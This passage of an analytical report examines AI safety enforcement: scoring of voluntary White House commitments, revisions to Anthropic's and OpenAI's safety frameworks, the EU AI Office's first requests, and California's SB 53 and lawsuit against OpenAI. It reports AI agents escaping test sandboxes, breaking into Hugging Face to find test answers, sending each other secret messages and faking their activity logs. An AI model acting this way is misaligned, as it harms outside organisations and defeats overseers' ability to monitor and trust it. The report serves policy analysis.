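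The department won $131.5 million from a delivery company, so it does not generally give in to business. Its weak enforcement of the hiring law seems to stem more from low priority, thin technical skill and a badly designed rule than from capture, and none of the accounts describes employers asking the department for leniency. If the new division gives the department the specialists it lacked and the department still waits for complaints about hiring software, money was not the main obstacle.

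### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers have also checked promises that no authority enforces. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The White House set up no system to check whether companies kept these commitments.

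Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford universities, searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

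The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had the six highest scores. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. The body of the paper gives this average as 22.9% in one place, but the individual company scores fit 17%.

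Unlike Wright and colleagues, Wang and colleagues give a company zero if it publishes nothing, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The scores therefore reflect only public evidence and may understate what companies do. This problem is greatest for the protection of model weights, because detailed descriptions of defences can help thieves. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each disclosed enough to score two points out of three, so security does not justify disclosing nothing.

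Other choices raise the scores. Eight companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling such content. Leaving out those automatic points would lower the average by about three percentage points. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

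The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers. Since about half of the final answers were yes, two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring depended heavily on judgment. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, and they question whether promises such as "empowering trust and safety teams" mean much. Only Google and Inflection got the point for that promise.

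The commitments also had a scope problem like the one in Local Law 144. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company's flagship model, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a company broke its commitments.

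High scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

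### Rating the safety frameworks themselves

Because a company can keep all its promises if they are easy to keep, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, rated the promises themselves. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), they scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most of the frameworks had no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear threshold for pausing development.

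SaferAI is independent of the developers but wants them to manage risk more strictly, and it chose the criteria, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The ratings also cover only the written frameworks, and a developer could ignore an excellent framework or be careful in practice despite a thin one. Finding out whether a framework protects anyone requires assessing both the text and the company's conduct. A rating also goes out of date when the company rewrites its framework, as Anthropic did less than three months after SaferAI's paper appeared.

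### How a company can loosen its own standard

Suppose a developer's framework requires outside experts to approve the safeguards before the release of any model that scores above 20% on a test of its ability to assist cyberattacks. A new model scores 26%, and the experts need three months. Releasing the model now would breach the framework. But the developer can make the same release compliant by first raising the threshold to 30%, replacing the threshold with a committee's judgment, or waiving outside approval whenever a competitor has released a similar model.

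If a company loosens its safety commitments before releasing a model that would have breached them, an assessor who compares each release only with the version in force that day will find no violations. The change may be justified, because the first thresholds were partly guesses and better tests can show that one was too low. To tell an improvement from an evasion, the assessor also needs to compare the release with the earlier version and know whether the company changed the text before or after it saw the model's results.

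Some laws, including California's SB 53, require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Where such a law leaves the content to the developer, a developer that revises its framework also changes what the authority can enforce. The enforcement gap can therefore grow even if no official is lenient, and anyone who compares a developer's conduct only with the current text would miss that growth.

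### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

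Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and weakened the company's pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the safety levels that organised the first version are now in an appendix of notes.

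Anthropic (2026) presented the change as an improvement, writing that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new text requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, and it sets rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models as a result, but a duty to report a risk does not require the company to stop because of it. New York's hiring law also requires disclosure without setting a limit, and its record suggests that disclosure works only if someone acts on what companies disclose. As with Gujarat's audits, the outside reviewers may also depend on the company for their next assignment.

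Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, defended the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that it had moved away from "hard commitments". He said Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though people had easily got the impression that the company was binding itself. His account is fair to the text, but it also shows how little the original pledge guaranteed. If the company can withdraw a promise to pause when pausing would hurt it, the promise would probably lapse in the situation it was written for. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its February 2026 article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

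A serious argument for the condition about competitors is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, a company with weaker safeguards may produce the dangerous model a few months later anyway. But if every developer adopts the condition, only one with a clear lead would have to pause. The pledges would then bind at most one company, and none in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. The condition also depends on the company's own estimate of its lead, which is hard for anyone else to check because rivals are secretive.

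Revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic issued four versions in the twenty months to May 2025 and five between February and July 2026, according to the changelog of version 3.4. The company keeps old versions online, which is good practice. Its list of versions includes marked-up comparisons for 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, the rewrite that changed the pledge to pause, so readers have to compare two differently organised documents to see what that rewrite removed.

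### A similar condition at OpenAI

OpenAI had added a condition about competitors ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

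These conditions are narrower than a general exemption for companies without a lead, and the announcement would at least alert outsiders. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, including whether its safeguards are still better than a rival's, which it may know little about. The same revision removed persuasion, such as the use of a model for political manipulation, from the risks the framework tracks, so no level of persuasive ability could breach it any longer. OpenAI said it would deal with that risk through its usage rules and other policies instead.

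## The European Union's first months of enforcing its AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is stronger than the White House commitments, which nobody enforced, and developers' own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. It binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to investigate and fine those companies through its AI Office. By early December 2026, the Office had asked many questions and imposed no penalty.

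### What model providers must do

The Act calls a company that puts a model on the market a provider. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, share information with businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

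The Act places further duties on providers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. It presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, protect them from theft, report serious incidents and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act sets no level at which a risk becomes too high, so much depends on the provider's own risk assessment.

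The duties on providers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could punish a breach. For models released before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

The code of practice that explains how to meet these duties has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, and others must do so another way. Signing does not create the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

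*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories, but the AI Office will have to judge whatever alternative evidence Meta offers.

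The code is a better standard for checking enforcement than a company's own framework because no single developer can change it. Under the safety chapter, however, each signatory must write a framework and define the risk it will accept, so the company still controls part of the standard. Signatories must explain revisions to their frameworks and send them to the AI Office, so officials should see a change like the one Anthropic made to its pause commitment in February 2026. Outsiders may never learn whether the officials objected.

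The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test the most advanced models, but a developer can go without them if it searches for qualified ones and finds none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken this duty without any change in wording.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission's powers over model providers form a rough sequence:

1. **Request for information.** The Office can demand the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
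2. **Model evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Corrective order.** The Commission can require a provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
4. **Fine.** For a deliberate or negligent breach, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

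The Commission does not have to go through every step, since it can fine a provider for obstructing a request or an evaluation. It can also hold a formal dialogue with the provider before ordering changes. If the provider offers commitments that satisfy the Commission, it can make them binding and close the matter. This can correct a problem quickly, but it leaves open whether the provider broke the law.

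A recent case under another law suggests that fines under the AI Act may be far below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The fine was about a quarter of 1% of the yearly turnover of Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10%. If the Commission used the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum, a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would pay about $15 million. Under Becker's condition, a fine of that size would not deter a breach worth $50 million, even if the fine were certain. But one fine is a weak basis for prediction.

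### The first requests

Published accounts disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, whose company represents model providers before the EU authorities, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August.

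The Commission asked two sets of questions. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

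The second set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* had described major developers' disclosures as vague in January 2026. After a year of informal contact, these companies were still falling short on duties that are fairly easy to check. The compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published how many companies the duties cover.

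Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", though he did not find them simple. In EU procedure, "simple" means that the authority has not issued the request by formal decision, which would put more pressure on the recipient. Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems under the Office's direct supervision, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer.

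Accounts differ on what happens when a model provider does not answer the Commission. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, reports that the Commission can fine a provider for a refusal alone. According to Euractiv, providers must answer, but the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone. Both can be true if the Commission has the power to fine a provider for refusing but prefers to warn it first.

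### Questions about the summer's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

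On a visit to Lisbon in November, Virkkunen announced more specific questions to both companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had sent them the previous Friday, 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

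The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had announced no model evaluation, corrective order or fine under these powers.

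The Commission was still at the first of the four steps. But it had gone back to the same two companies when their answers did not satisfy it, which a regulator that had given up would be unlikely to do. Four months is also a short time. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, an AI Act fine in these cases would come around the end of 2028, when the models in question will probably be obsolete.

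The Commission's difficulty detecting breaches is more worrying. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office, has warned that many incidents may go unreported. Nobody can calculate what share of breaches the Office detects, because there is no independent check of how many occurred.

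### Dialogue first

The European Commission describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" and says that formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. It says the start of enforcement did not change this approach, though the dialogues might intensify. An official told Soares that the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue".

This is close to the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, for sensible reasons. The duties are new, and officials learn things in conversation that a formal demand might not bring out. But dialogue leaves little public evidence. By leaving out providers it already talked to, the Commission rewarded companies for being open, but also produced the thinnest formal record for the companies closest to it. If an official in one of those dialogues accepted a poor risk assessment, outsiders could not find out.

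In July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began, researchers and civil society groups asked it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which rated developers' frameworks, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence". That was too harsh, since Reuters reported the next day that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

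In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three groups that work on AI policy, called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they also argued that the EU should be able to verify providers' own declarations, for instance on computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on them. The groups already favoured strict rules, but their point about verification is strong, because the Gujarat auditors' reports also looked satisfactory until somebody repeated the measurements.

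### Who does the checking

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. About half worked in the two teams closest to enforcement, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38). Other counts are close to the size of one of these teams. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the evaluation unit, and Touzet estimated that about 35 people worked on enforcement.

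The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the two teams, the total would be 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure comes from an advocacy group, but the Office is still small for a body that must read dozens of replies about copyright, assess the safety practices of the most advanced developers and prepare cases that may end in court.

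The AI Office may come to depend less on companies. The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and is building secure test environments so that it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission probably needs that contact to get access to their models, but it also gives the companies a chance to influence how the Office will test the models.

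### The exemption for testing before release

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Legislators had a good reason for this exemption, because a laboratory could hardly work if each experiment had to meet the rules for a finished product. But they seem not to have considered that a model might attack another company during a test.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the rules in the testing phase, but that they become enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both statements and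 adds that the Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU.

The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which helps the Commission, but the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials, not accidents. Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a case on that basis, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

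Some of the dispute may depend on dates. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If that model was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, an exemption for activity before release would be a weaker defence.

Even the Commission's broader reading would leave a large gap, because it depends on where the harm occurs. Suppose two developers run the same badly isolated test. One agent attacks a company with European customers. Engineers stop the other after it reaches the internet but before it does anything. The official's reasoning covers only the first developer, although both were equally careless. It gives regulators no clear right to investigate near misses, from which they can learn a great deal.

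This weakness is in the law, and here the regulator is arguing for more power over companies. That counts against the idea that industry has captured the AI Office. Companies may have influenced legislators to include the exemption, but universities and researchers had their own reasons to want it.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

The clearest retreat was a delay to a different part of the Act, its rules for high-risk systems. Amendments known as the AI omnibus postponed these rules by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by a year for high-risk systems inside regulated products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). The European Parliament approved the amendments in a resolution of 16 June 2026, less than seven weeks before the first of these rules would have applied.

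The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the harmonised standards were late. It also cited competitiveness, saying it wanted a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly implementation". Under its original plan, the rules would have started once standards and supporting bodies were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. The adopted text uses fixed dates, so further delays in the standards committee will not automatically give more time to companies that want it.

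In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter calling for a two-year pause on the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson ruled out a pause, but the Commission proposed one four months later. The US government was also pressing for lighter regulation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

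The companies' letter had also asked for a delay to the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on time. The same amendments added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

### Applying Carpenter's test

The postponement comes closer to meeting Carpenter's test than anything the AI Office has done. The original dates are a benchmark, the policy moved away from them, and companies openly sought the change. It is unclear how far the companies caused it. Legislators might have made the same decision without any letter because the standards were late, and enforcing a rule that nobody knows how to meet would have served the public badly.

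Late standards do not seem to explain the whole delay, because a duty that does not depend on them was also postponed. Certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them, but only from December 2027. The reason could be innocent, because the Commission was still consulting on a template for these assessments in November 2026 and may have wanted a single date for related duties. To find out, an investigator would need the record of who asked legislators to delay this duty and what reasons they gave.

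Industry may also be partly responsible for the standards' lateness, as some people suspected during the dispute over the ISO management standard. Proof that companies slowed the standards to postpone the law would be strong evidence of capture, but nobody has produced any.

For the rules on general-purpose models, the evidence points mostly to causes other than capture. The Office had few staff, its powers were new, and lawyers disputed whether they covered the most serious incidents. No published account shows a company persuading officials to drop a question or accept a breach, though such persuasion would be hard to see in the private dialogues. Capture would be easier to see in the decision on the 38 proposed posts. If legislators refuse to fund them after companies have lobbied against the money, the staff shortage will start to look like a result of capture.

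Foreign policy is harder to separate from industry influence. After the Google fine, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most of the leading developers are American, so the Commission has a reason to hesitate regardless of its opinion of them. A commissioner who delayed a case to avoid tariffs would be making a political choice, but the companies might have asked Washington to threaten the tariffs. Carpenter's test would then require evidence that the companies influenced the US government and that the US government influenced the Commission.

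Trump's remarks did not cause the postponement, because Parliament had approved it a month earlier. They could still affect the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the decision to open proceedings might slip to January, but a delay of a few weeks is normal in a large administration and would not prove that the remarks had any effect. Documents showing that officials had found a breach and then set the case aside during trade talks would be much stronger evidence.

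## Enforcement of state and federal AI safety rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the states have gone furthest in regulating it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that summer's incidents, eight days before OpenAI and Anthropic answered the European Commission's latest questions about them. SB 53, California's statute for the most advanced AI developers, had been in force for ten months, but Bonta relied mainly on much older laws.

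### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, a law firm's summary, these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. If they materially change the framework, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

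Legislators let companies decide what their frameworks contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, which the committee summarised as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer whose framework commits it to few precautions can therefore comply by taking only those.

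Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a regular summary of the risks from using their own models internally. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

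Only the attorney general can sue over a breach. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue over the retaliation, but a public-interest group of the kind Ayres and Braithwaite wanted could not sue if the attorney general chose not to. Nor could it use California's public records law to obtain incident reports and risk summaries, because *SB 53* exempts them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that state officials may share the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies. The exemption protects trade secrets and hides weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing the incidents that companies report with those that occur.

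Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's case for stricter rules, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must wait for press reports, employee tips or the attorney general's own suspicions. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the design, arguing that because nobody yet agrees on how to define dangerous behaviour in a model, a law should first produce the information that better rules would need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing such laws, takes a similar view of SB 53's purpose. By this reasoning, the law succeeds if the state learns about the incidents that matter.

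According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, an undated guide for company lawyers, the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering only contact details.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, though it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. A few days later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, alleged that the release violated the framework and therefore the law.

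The dispute concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied in its safety report that they were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

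OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that its indirect tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts had confirmed this. The Midas Project answered that the wording was clear and that indirect tests could not establish that the model lacked autonomy. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on the allegation appears to have followed.

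OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether its model met the condition, and explained afterwards what it had meant. In a contract dispute, a court will often read an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such principle, so a developer benefits from writing its framework vaguely, at least until a judge rules on a case. Legislators could remove that advantage by requiring the stricter reading whenever a framework is ambiguous. Developers might respond by promising less, but they would have to do so openly before release.

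OpenAI may still have been right about what it originally intended. If an earlier draft or internal guidance tied the safeguards to autonomy, the dispute would be about careless wording. Unlike the public, the attorney general could ask for those documents.

The penalty would also have been small, at most $1 million for one proven violation. By Becker's condition, a fine of that size would not deter OpenAI if a few weeks' delay cost the company more.

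### An incident that nobody had to report

In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the test, the agents found an unknown weakness in a server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Roughly 700 agents took part.

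The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute five months earlier concerned safeguards against this general kind of behaviour. The Hugging Face attack involved other models and began in a research environment, so it does not show that the February release broke the framework.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Pho (2026) covered the hearing for the San Francisco outlet Mission Local in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The attack plainly did not fit most of the law's definition of a critical incident, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

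The remaining part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls. It is harder to dismiss because the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to elicit software hacking rather than falsified logs, so the exception arguably did not apply. The deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, however, and reasonable officials could disagree about whether it did.

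The office therefore chose the narrower of two defensible readings. No published account suggests that OpenAI asked it to. The choice still defeats the purpose that SB 53's defenders claim for the law, because the most informative AI incident of the year fell outside the reporting system meant to collect such information.

The public learned the details from OpenAI and from two outside groups it allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that test AI systems and study their risks. OpenAI set the terms, limiting them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying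 with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

### How the law came to be narrow

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had first written a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 left out both requirements. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though he had reason to defend his vetoed bill and was running for Congress. Nobody can test his claim, but a yearly audit might have found that test environments leaked.

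Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047. Company influence may not explain the whole difference between the two bills, however, because eight members of Congress from California also urged a veto of SB 1047, which they did because they thought the risks were hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in September 2026 that they did not regret it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. If this was capture, it happened in the legislative process, and the Office of Emergency Services was left with the resulting law.

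OpenAI's position has since changed. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, in a letter that did not mention SB 53. A year later, after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

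AI Central's newsletter commentary *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* takes such proposals as a sign that the companies at fault are writing the regulatory response. It argues that audits and similar duties burden smaller rivals without addressing the engineering failures behind the attack. The point about smaller rivals is Stigler's, and it deserves attention when legislators set thresholds. The criticism about engineering failures does not fit OpenAI's August proposal. The agents were able to continue because monitoring was missing, and the proposal covers that monitoring.

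### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, but another account gives October. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure and closely monitored environments while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK.

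He also describes an episode on 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger security, in which an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. He says OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the allegation is true, OpenAI would have passed an audit that only checked whether it had a monitoring system, even though its response failed.

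The dispute over information is as serious as the incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. Even so, the investigation produced the figure of more than 80, which neither SB 53's reporting system nor OpenAI's public disclosures had revealed.

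### Where SB 53 fits in the complaint

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. It does not cite SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under each of the two cited laws.

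SB 53 could still support the case. A business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law because it breaks another statute, so a prosecutor can base a claim under that law on a breach of SB 53. Bonta's introduction to the complaint contains no such argument, and press accounts of the case do not report one. He is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. A separate claim under SB 53 would have allowed him to ask for up to $1 million.

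Yet he alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids. The statute covers only the published framework, though, and OpenAI may have made its promises about secure testing elsewhere. Lawyers could also spend years arguing over what a framework's words mean, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests. A claim that OpenAI misled the public avoids that argument, because a court can compare what the company said with what it did.

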